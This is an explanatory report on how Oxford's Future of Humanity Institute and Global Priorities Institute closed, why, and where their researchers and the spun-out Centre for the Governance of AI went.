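# Where Oxford's existential-risk researchers went after the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute closed

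## The two Oxford institutes and how they closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. GPI opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director and closed at the end of July 2025.

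FHI was best known for studying existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Standard candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that people can no longer control. FHI researchers also studied macrostrategy, or how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future, and were early to research AI governance, the policies, institutions and rules that shape how people develop and use AI. GPI did academic research, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources, a field called global priorities research.

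Both institutes had close ties to effective altruism, a movement partly founded in Oxford that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many people regard Toby Ord of FHI and William MacAskill of GPI as its co-founders. Researchers at both institutes also helped develop longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

In this report, "staff at closure" are the people an institute still employed when it closed. "Earlier leavers" are those who left before then for any reason, including both a researcher who took a better offer in 2016 and one whose contract ran out in 2022 while the institute could not hire. A "spin-out" is a research group that leaves the university and becomes a separate legal body. A "successor organisation" takes over an institute's people, its research questions, or both.

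### FHI before the freeze

FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who in 2005 gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on the institute by the journalist Tom Ough (2025). One of the first recruits, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, stayed to the end and wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. The warning matters because most of what outsiders know about FHI's inner workings comes from him and from the former staff Ough interviewed.

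In its early years, FHI employed three researchers besides the director. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union would fund it, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. They also organised a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and drew up a technical roadmap for emulating a human brain in software. FHI shifted towards AI gradually. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

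After the book, FHI grew quickly. It set up a biosecurity team and, in 2017, a Governance of AI Program that became its largest group before spinning out in 2021. In 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years at the institute with wide freedom to choose their topics. FHI also had scholarships for doctoral students from across the university. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg remembers desks in every corner of Littlegate House, the office block FHI had occupied since the start.

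Bostrom tried to keep ordinary academic life out of FHI. His researchers did not have to teach, and they felt less and less need to publish in the usual journals. By the late 2010s, Ough reports, FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, had more money and press attention than the faculty did, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. It still depended on the faculty for every appointment and payment.

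### Money, contracts and 308 emails

For its first decade FHI was short of money. By Sandberg's figures, James Martin's school at Oxford provided about £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014, the reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for work on flawed catastrophe models, and private donors gave under £1 million. The success of *Superintelligence* brought in larger sums, including €2 million from the European Research Council. The largest funder by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and in 2018 promised up to £13.3 million, roughly three times the combined total from Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors in FHI's first eleven years.

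The 2018 award was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The Oxford Martin School announced at the time that £6 million was committed up front and that further funds were for recruiting staff. The award was meant to support work on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, launch the Research Scholars Programme and pay for up to eight graduate students.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, lists a different total on its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, of up to $13,428,434 over three years, with $12,250,810 committed and the rest conditional on successful hiring. In the summer of 2018, £13.3 million was worth around $17 million, so the two figures cannot both describe the original promise. Open Philanthropy changed the amount on its page five times between November 2018 and January 2021. A gradual reduction as planned hires fell through would explain the gap, but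 the page includes no reason for the changes.

Either way, FHI could use much of this money only by hiring people, which it had to do through the faculty. Sandberg writes that a large part of the award remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and later refused to allow them. A loss of donor interest was therefore not the reason FHI closed. The encyclopaedia entry *Future of Humanity Institute* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, put the total of Open Philanthropy's grants at over $20 million as of July 2022.

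FHI's short contracts also made it vulnerable. Bostrom hired people for two or three years at a time. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford is close to impossible, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. He guesses that perhaps 30 per cent of recruits got an offer to stay after their first contract.

Such an institute has to keep hiring to stay the same size. If 40 people are on contracts of at most three years, 30 per cent of them are renewed and all recruitment stops, about a dozen remain three years later. This estimate is crude, since some senior people had been there for a decade and a director who cannot recruit will presumably try to extend more contracts. But a hiring freeze still shrinks an institute of this kind faster than a department of tenured professors. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the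 End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg conceded that the short contracts had been bad for people's careers and "really bit us once we could not hire".

Paperwork was another problem at FHI. Its administrators had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty of Philosophy, so that the institute could spend it, after the funder had approved the grant and the university had accepted it. Carrick Flynn, a Yale-trained lawyer who did administrative work at FHI, confirmed in the discussion under Pablo's forum post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the emails were his. At five minutes an email, that comes to about 26 hours of work. It is unclear whether a typical grant took nearly as long, and staff surely remembered this one because it was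 so bad.

Sometimes the friction stopped a project. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a forecasting effort in the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, especially because the money was for hiring outside software engineers. The expansion never took place. Kulveit told Ough that crises and university grants offices operate on different timescales.

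### The freeze and the last four years

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement dates the start of its decline to 2020, when "the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring." Ough places the hiring freeze in late 2020 and attributes it to the university, so it is not quite clear whether the faculty or the university made the decision. The reasons are also unclear, because the university answered Ough's detailed list of questions with only a short general statement.

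The freeze had exceptions. FHI could sometimes negotiate a temporary lifting of the freeze on hiring, and Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 over two years, payable through the university, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. The listing doesn't prove that FHI was able to spend the money. Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university.

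The freeze's ban on hiring seems to have harmed FHI more than its ban on fundraising. An anonymous commenter under Pablo's post argued that FHI must still have had about £10 million in the bank in 2020, so a ban on raising more could not have forced it to close. The commenter inferred that figure from the published grants, and it may well be too high, since part of the 2018 award depended on hires. The argument still holds with a smaller figure, because FHI had money it could not use to hire staff.

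FHI was also losing people. The AI governance team left in 2021, which Sandberg says was to escape the faculty's restrictions, and Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and had at times worked 21 or 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then the headcount was back to what it had been when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on secondment, who worked a fraction of her hours. That same year, FHI lost the ability to update its own website.

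In 2021, during the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House on Mill Street, a former school that had become offices for FHI, GPI and several nonprofits, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. People from the different organisations were meant to meet over lunch. University rules still applied to FHI's staff, who were not allowed to use the building's nap room. Ough thinks the move made intellectual sense but may have hurt relations with the faculty, where few people had shown much interest in effective altruism. The timing was also unlucky. In the summer of 2022 many people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. His business collapsed that autumn, and the discovery of his fraud damaged those associated with him.

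Senior staff looked for a way out. They considered having Bostrom keep control of the research while a chief executive took over management, joining one of Oxford's self-governing colleges, or leaving the university altogether, as the governance team had done. FHI also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about moving there. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the connection, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough offers no evidence for this suspicion. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but this failed too, and by the staff's own account the university did not take it well.

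In January 2023 a scandal broke over an email that Bostrom had sent in 1996, when he was 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group devoted to radically improving the human body and lifespan. In a thread about offensive ways of saying things, Bostrom gave the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of a blunt sentence he liked and believed to be true. He used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear it. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned fierce critic of the movement, found the email. Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish it and published it first, on 9 January, with an apology that Sandberg posted on Twitter.

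Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair, and said the question of genetic contributions to group differences was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had its roots in eugenics. Some FHI staff also thought badly of the apology.

The university suspended Bostrom and, with the faculty, investigated him. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. His staff asked the university about the institute's future, but according to Ough's sources, the university refused to discuss it with them, saying it was a matter for the director. In August 2023, a university representative told Bostrom that the investigation had not found him to be racist or to hold racist opinions, and that the university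 regarded his apology as sincere. He then returned to work.

The email did not cause the freeze, which was more than two years old when the email came out. It is harder to rule out as a cause of the decision that ended FHI. In late 2023, only months after the investigation, the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with this, and that the university had said no, explaining that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is Bostrom's account of a private exchange, but Oxford has not contradicted it. The affair did leave FHI without a working director for part of 2023, when it most needed someone to negotiate.

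The closure was badly organised. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, was at his desk in Trajan House when a university IT worker told him that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. The university then forbade the building's other tenants to use the room FHI had left empty. Ord arranged an evening at a pub, which staff called the wake, and in his eulogy described the institute's death as "over-determined". Ord, Sandberg, Bostrom and the engineer Eric Drexler were among the staff when FHI closed. Cotton-Barratt, Singh, Kulveit and the members of the governance team had left earlier.

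### Who was to blame

Several former staff hold the faculty responsible. "FHI died because Oxford killed it," Flynn wrote under Pablo's post, describing a struggle of several years that ruined the health of some of the people who kept the place running. Sandberg calls the last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom thinks the two bodies had incompatible ideas of what a university post is. He says the faculty hires a specialist in ancient philosophy and replaces them with another forty years later, while FHI wanted to change direction whenever its researchers saw something more important. In Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article of November 2024, he said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules seemed designed to "throw sand into the gears". Several staff told Ough that matters got worse after a new faculty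 chair, who declined to comment, arrived in 2018.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees. He dealt with the faculty for four years as FHI's administrator and later ran a sister institute in Cambridge. In a comment on Pablo's post, he wrote that the biggest single cause of the outcome was probably "garden variety incompetence on Bostrom's part" in managing the relationship. He said that the breakdown in his time "was really not one-sided" and that FHI was badly hurt by being uncooperative. It also bothered him that managers praised administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary. He thought the situation was still fixable early on, and believed he had partly repaired relations with the faculty himself, at least for a while.

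Cotton-Barratt had come to a similar view while working at the institute. In his resignation letter of August 2021, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt addressed the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI staff and some allies, and somebody else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and estimated that it set FHI back about a year administratively. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic style had overridden the signs that something was wrong.

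Most of the faculty's known complaints are small. According to stories Ough collected, FHI staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. It is hard to believe that a university would close an institute over these complaints, which seem more like the irritations of people who had already stopped getting on. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the deeper trouble was that the faculty counted papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", so neither side saw much merit in the other's work.

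The university has said very little about the closure. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, includes a spokesperson's statement calling it a "difficult decision" and thanking the research team for an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity. Asked again later, the university told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work. Neither statement gives a reason, and the closest thing to one, the remark about operational bandwidth, comes from Bostrom.

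The evidence is lopsided, because nobody from the faculty has given its side on the record. Flynn and Bostrom were parties to the quarrel. Ó hÉigeartaigh knows directly only about the years before the freeze, so he is a better witness to how the relationship went wrong than to what the faculty did in 2020. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because the faculty could have been slow and hostile and FHI could have done much to cause that. Sandberg more or less accepts both. Alongside his complaints about suffocation, he writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", that it made serious missteps in dealing with other parts of the university, and that its informal structure did not suit its later size. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he says FHI "grew too big for its hole", comparing it to a fish and Oxford to a coral reef full of crevices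 where odd fish can hide.

According to Ough's chapter, FHI staff brainstormed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document in 2019 and voted on the suggestions. Many people suggested trouble with the administration, and some specifically named a hiring freeze. This counts somewhat against the institute, because staff saw the danger at least a year in advance, when they had money, about 40 colleagues and presumably more bargaining power than they would ever have again. By all the accounts Ough gathered, Bostrom still spent little time on relations with the faculty. It is unclear whether more attention would have saved FHI. Sandberg and Bostrom plainly doubt that the two cultures could have coexisted at that size, and the governance team avoided the problem by leaving.

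### The Global Priorities Institute

People who blamed FHI's management for its closure could point to GPI, which belonged to the same faculty, had offices in the same building, took money from the same foundation and worked on overlapping questions. Ough pointed out in November 2024 that this "comparable organization has survived the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy", and described GPI as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". His book repeated the point in 2025, but GPI closed in July of that year.

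The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had certainly been more conventional. Its closing page describes an interdisciplinary institute for philosophy, economics and psychology that set out to answer unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, and to interest other academics in them. In seven years it hosted 20 workshops and two series of memorial lectures, ran a summer fellowship and trained young economists who went on to places such as Stanford and MIT. Its researchers published in the leading philosophy journals on the ethics of the far future and on how to act when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. Later they worked increasingly on AI, including whether arguments for catastrophic risk are sound, how to design an AI agent that does not resist being shut down, and whether digital minds could have interests of their own. The publication list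 marks about two dozen authors as GPI staff over the institute's whole life, so there were probably fewer at any one time.

The page gives the date GPI closed but no reason. It says that a community of interested researchers will continue many parts of its work, and readers can sign up there for news of any future venture with the same mission. No public explanation has come to light from the university or from GPI's directors or funders.

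The available record does not establish why GPI closed. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs, following earlier support in August 2022. Some time after February 2023, it made two further grants totalling £2,395,000, partly through the Effective Ventures Foundation and partly through Oxford. GPI thus depended on philanthropic money and was still receiving substantial amounts well after its founding. It is unknown whether Open Philanthropy later declined to renew its support.

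GPI had also changed directors, with the economist Eva Vivalt succeeding Greaves. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt explained that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job and would return there in the autumn to teach. Because she had a post to go back to, GPI may eventually have needed another director, but this is a guess, and nothing published connects her position with the closure.

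There are also no reports of a hiring freeze at GPI, or of a quarrel with the faculty like FHI's. The Faculty of Philosophy may have got rid of both institutes, but two closures within sixteen months are thin evidence of that. GPI's closure does weaken the argument based on its earlier survival. Better manners and more journal articles may have spared GPI the treatment FHI received, but they did not secure it a permanent place at Oxford.

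## The Centre for the Governance of AI: the group that left early

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a group inside FHI. It and the people who set it up left the university in 2021, almost three years before FHI closed and four years before GPI did. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak, and its main office was in London.

### A job offer and a way out

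GovAI grew out of two groups. The first was a research group on the global politics of AI that formed at Yale in 2016, with Ben Garfinkel among its founding members. The second was FHI's Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up in 2017. According to Sandberg, the thinking behind the programme was that even a full technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely is a separate problem. GovAI's own short history says that Dafoe, by then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as the successor to both groups.

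*The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's post to the effective altruism community, explains that the group's departure began with a senior role for Dafoe at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The university told the group that he could not hold both posts, but GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did. GovAI then chose to become an independent nonprofit. The post adds that its members had already considered this because they expected "much lower administrative overhead" and room for new activities. Most of them worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

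The post does not mention the hiring freeze, while Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions and leaves out DeepMind. Both explanations can be true, since Dafoe's job offer explains the timing and the restrictions help to explain the choice to leave. In GovAI's report on 2021, Garfinkel described greater flexibility in "hiring, fundraising, operations management, and program development" as a particularly significant result of leaving Oxford, and the freeze had covered hiring and fundraising. GovAI also had reason to be tactful in its announcement, because several of the people it hoped to involve still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval. The freeze was probably a strong reason to go, but nothing published suggests that the group would have left in 2021 without Dafoe's offer.

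GovAI's date of independence depends on which event is counted. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an encyclopaedia entry, puts it in June 2021, which is probably when the announcement appeared. GovAI was then still forming a board and raising money, and it relaunched on its social media account and elsewhere on 28 October. Even then it was not a separate legal body. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an existing charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, providing the legal and financial structure it lacked.

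That arrangement lasted until 2024, by which time the sponsor was called Effective Ventures. Although GovAI first became independent in Oxford, its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure as an American charity that wholly controls a British subsidiary, a nonprofit company limited by guarantee.

Few people made the move. The GovAI relaunch post lists Garfinkel as acting director, Dafoe as president and eight others in the core team, with another FHI researcher, Toby Shevlane, about to join. Some had academic posts elsewhere, such as the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. Toby Ord joined the advisory board but stayed at FHI until it closed. GovAI stayed in Trajan House, which it shared with FHI for a time.

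GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 from Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (through the Survival and Flourishing Fund), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and one anonymous donor. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a little over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy was also FHI's largest funder.

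### Who runs it

According to the first announcement of his new job, Dafoe would continue to co-lead GovAI while working for DeepMind. A forum user objected at once, arguing that regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price, so a DeepMind employee would have an interest in what GovAI did and didn't publish on the subject. GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation, that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that it was aiming for a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. It soon stated on its website that it did not currently accept money from private companies.

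Oxford has not explained why it refused the dual appointment. The refusal would have kept the two jobs separate, but outside the university GovAI had to set its own rules. The conflict of interest eased in 2024, when a formal board of directors replaced the advisory board. Dafoe, a DeepMind executive, left the board, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked for GovAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy.

Garfinkel has run GovAI throughout and is now its executive director. FHI alumni still hold prominent positions there. Ord is on the board, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator who put most of the blame for the quarrel with the faculty on Bostrom, joined it in early 2025. Georg Arndt, the chief of staff, is a former FHI project manager.

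### From ten people to forty

GovAI grew slowly at first and then very fast. It had 25 people in May 2024, a month after FHI closed, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). The figures below come from that report and the next two, the last of which is the *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Staff numbers include researchers in one-year visiting posts.

| Year | Staff at year end | Spending | Three-month fellows | Fellowship applications |
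|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not given | not given | 12 | not given |
| 2023 | about 20 | $3.9m | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07m | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9m | 81 | 18,000 |

Garfinkel's foreword to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows instead of 81, but the 125 per cent growth rate later in the report fits 81. Six more staff were due to start in January 2026, and GovAI planned to take about 100 fellows that year.

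The fellowships are GovAI's main training programme. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project of their own choosing, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. GovAI also appoints Research Scholars for a year at a time (15 in 2025) and lends some to governments and international bodies.

About 60 per cent of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields. Fellows who finished in 2025 went to the UK's AI Security Institute, to think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, and to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Earlier fellows joined the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, OpenAI and RAND, the American policy research organisation.

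It is hard to know how much of this is due to GovAI. It accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2025, and people selected that rigorously might well have found jobs in the field without it. In a survey of alumni, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent, but people are poor judges of what would otherwise have happened to them, especially when an organisation that helped them is asking.

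GovAI also loses staff to the same employers. Anne le Roux, a member of the founding team, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had expanded the fellowship from a cohort of four, also went to Anthropic. Lennart Heim joined as a fellow with little experience, became one of the best-known researchers on using computing power to govern AI, and left for RAND about two years after joining.

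### From Oxford to King's Cross

In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, where it held a launch party on 5 June. It had said in the 2024 report that the move would give it a larger pool of people to hire, bring it closer to policymakers and strengthen its links with other civil society organisations. Space was another reason, as GovAI had expected a year earlier to outgrow its Oxford office.

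GovAI does not connect the move with FHI's closure in any of its reports, and by then it had little left to lose from the closure. It acknowledged in its 2024 report that moving to another city would disrupt the staff. The move was also expensive. Facilities and equipment took about a tenth of GovAI's spending in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025, which works out at roughly $0.6 million and $2.4 million, although the second figure includes the one-off cost of fitting out the office.

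GovAI's remaining ties to Oxford are personal. Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group inside the university. Robert Trager, who was in GovAI's core team at the relaunch, co-directs the initiative. He was still GovAI's international governance lead in 2025, according to the acknowledgments in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

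GovAI has most recently expanded in Washington, where it ran its first American fellowship in October 2025 and planned to open an office and hold a larger fellowship in 2026. It also wants more of its research to be useful to American policymakers.

### What independence changed

Hiring changed most. Sandberg says that senior appointments from outside philosophy were nearly impossible to arrange at FHI, and that the university's preference for conventional academic careers practically blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. GovAI's Research Scholars in May 2024 included a former American diplomat, a former adviser at the UK Treasury and a startup founder who had managed the production of an international scientific report on AI safety. The Faculty of Philosophy probably would not have appointed any of them.

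GovAI does not publish its pay scales, but its staff costs, including taxes and visas, came to about $7.1 million in 2025. It had an average of 35 staff, plus 81 fellows for a quarter of a year each, so it spent around $130,000 per person per year. Permanent staff presumably cost more and fellows less, but the estimate is too rough to show whether people earn more than they would have at Oxford.

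When GovAI left its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024, it had to take over the administrative work Effective Ventures had been doing, and its operations team more than doubled. By its own count, 17 of its 40 staff were on the research team at the end of 2025, though it is unclear whether this includes all the Research Scholars. Unlike FHI's administrators, GovAI's answer to GovAI itself, so Garfinkel can intervene if a grant is slow to reach its account.

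The group has gained more access to government than it had at FHI, whose staff gave evidence to Parliament and in several cases took temporary government posts. GovAI has done the same on a larger scale. It lent staff to the UK's technology department around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. A year later, it held a conference with the AI Security Institute on companies' safety commitments, with 100 participants and 51 papers. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Jade Leung, who was part of the original programme at FHI, is now the prime minister's AI adviser.

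Much of this would have happened wherever GovAI was based, because governments everywhere became interested in AI in 2023 and had few experts to ask. Independence mattered because it let GovAI hire people to meet the demand, while FHI had a hiring freeze that year and, for much of it, a suspended director.

The losses are harder to measure. FHI's scholarships drew in Oxford doctoral students from fields as far apart as law and zoology. As a nonprofit outside the university, GovAI cannot award doctorates. It employs people who are studying for one elsewhere, but its own programmes last three months or a year, which is too short for doctoral training.

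Its research has also become more practical. The 2021 list includes articles in *Security Studies*, *The Journal of Politics* and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, on topics such as coercion and reputation in international crises, and a GovAI report on the failed 1946 plan to put nuclear weapons under international control. GovAI's staff still publish in scientific journals and at computing conferences, but most of the 2025 list is reports and working papers on questions that a regulator or company might face within a year or two, such as how to audit a safety framework. This change may benefit the world, as GovAI plainly believes, but the newer work is less likely to earn anyone a professorship.

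Independence did not reduce the group's reliance on a few donors. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another $3 million grant, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and in 2024 GovAI was about to secure a further commitment that would cover most of its expenses for two years. GovAI planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2024 to find other donors, then planned the same hire for 2025, but the 2025 report does not mention one. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still heads the list of supporters. If it stopped funding GovAI, the group would have no university to fall back on, though FHI's history suggests that a university offers little protection.

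### A year's work on bioterrorism

Luca Righetti's 2025 project is a good example of how GovAI now works. He joined early that year and started a team to model the threats that advanced AI might pose. In July he presented work on biological risk at the London office, and in December GovAI published his report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, but governments cannot tell from a test score how worried they should be. Righetti built a simple model to convert test scores into estimates of risk, using historical cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering degree who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The estimated yearly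 chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. Righetti puts the harm at 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points). The result therefore depends heavily on both how bad the epidemics would be and how likely they are. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

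This project would not have looked odd at FHI, which had a biosecurity team, but its speed would have been unusual there. Righetti arrived, built a team and published within a year, and GovAI arranged its own panel of reviewers instead of waiting for a journal's. John Halstead, who had joined GovAI as a Research Scholar and been given a more permanent post, then took over the team. After 2020, FHI would have needed an exception to the freeze for each of those appointments.

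### Could FHI have done the same?

GovAI may show what FHI could have become had it left in time. The comparison is unusually close because in late 2021 the two groups shared a building, a main funder and some of their people, but only FHI was subject to the faculty's rules. GovAI grew while FHI shrank. This is good evidence that the rules, rather than a shortage of money or willing recruits, stopped FHI from replacing the people it lost.

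GovAI's record is weaker evidence about what FHI would have been like outside Oxford. FHI's staff considered leaving but stayed because they valued the connection with the university. GovAI had less to lose, because most of its members already worked elsewhere and its audience in governments and companies cared more about useful advice than about an Oxford affiliation. FHI's researchers were mostly in Oxford and drew on students and colleagues from other departments. They also worked on questions such as the long-run limits of civilisation or the moral status of digital minds, where a university's name helps to persuade people that the subject is serious. GovAI's record suggests that a group can keep its standing in policy circles after leaving Oxford, but it is not evidence that the group can keep its access to doctoral students.

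Demand for the work also differed. GovAI left about eighteen months before governments began urgently seeking advice on AI. No comparable demand has appeared for macrostrategy, and an independent FHI would have needed donors willing to fund it indefinitely. Open Philanthropy might have done so, given how much it had already promised. Independence would not have solved the management problems that Cotton-Barratt described in his resignation letter, either. GovAI spent much of its first years working on management structures and looking for a chief of staff, work that Bostrom had shown little wish to do.

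GovAI has changed since it left. In 2021 it described its mission as "helping humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", and wrote in its announcement about supporting the longtermist AI governance community. By the 2025 report it said it was helping "decision-makers" navigate the same transition, and Garfinkel's foreword was about productivity, jobs and national security. An independent FHI would probably have survived, but it would have faced some of the same pressure to be useful to particular people soon. Sandberg counted the organisations that came out of FHI as a success, while noting that many "are not FHI-like or have different goals".

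## Where the Future of Humanity Institute's other researchers went

The AI governance team left FHI together. Nearly everyone else left individually over about sixteen years, many of them well before the university closed the institute. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. An overview of AI safety research from around 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, put the total at about 20, including three or so in a group formed in 2021 to study the incentives of AI systems. That figure is an outsider's guess, but it fits with the headcount being back at its 2017 level when Tanya Singh left in June 2022. No known count exists for April 2024. If FHI had 20 people in 2022 and kept losing them, fewer than 20 lost their jobs when it closed.

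### The roster

Five people are known to have been at FHI when it closed, and later work is known for four of them. It is also known for 13 people who left earlier or on an unclear date, not counting the governance team. Eight of the 13 are in the table, and the other five were in the first group of Research Scholars, described below. Most of the jobs date from 2024, and some people will have moved again since.

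| Name | Role at FHI | Left | Next known post | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | director | at closure | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | not given |
| Toby Ord | senior researcher | at closure | Oxford Martin School | Oxford |
| Anders Sandberg | senior research fellow | at closure | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | Stockholm |
| Eric Drexler | senior researcher | at closure | AI governance and strategy, employer not given | not given |
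| Lewis Hammond | AI researcher | at closure | not traced | not traced |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | administrator | after 2013 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge |
| SJ Beard | research fellow in philosophy | 2016 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge |
| Jan Leike | AI safety researcher | not given | DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic | San Francisco |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | head of the Research Scholars Programme | 2021 | Forethought | Oxford |
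| Fin Moorhouse | research scholar | not given | Forethought | Oxford |
| Cassidy Nelson | co-lead of the biotechnology team | between 2020 and 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher | not given | co-founder of an AI start-up | not given |
| Katja Grace | researcher on AI forecasts | not given | AI Impacts | Berkeley |

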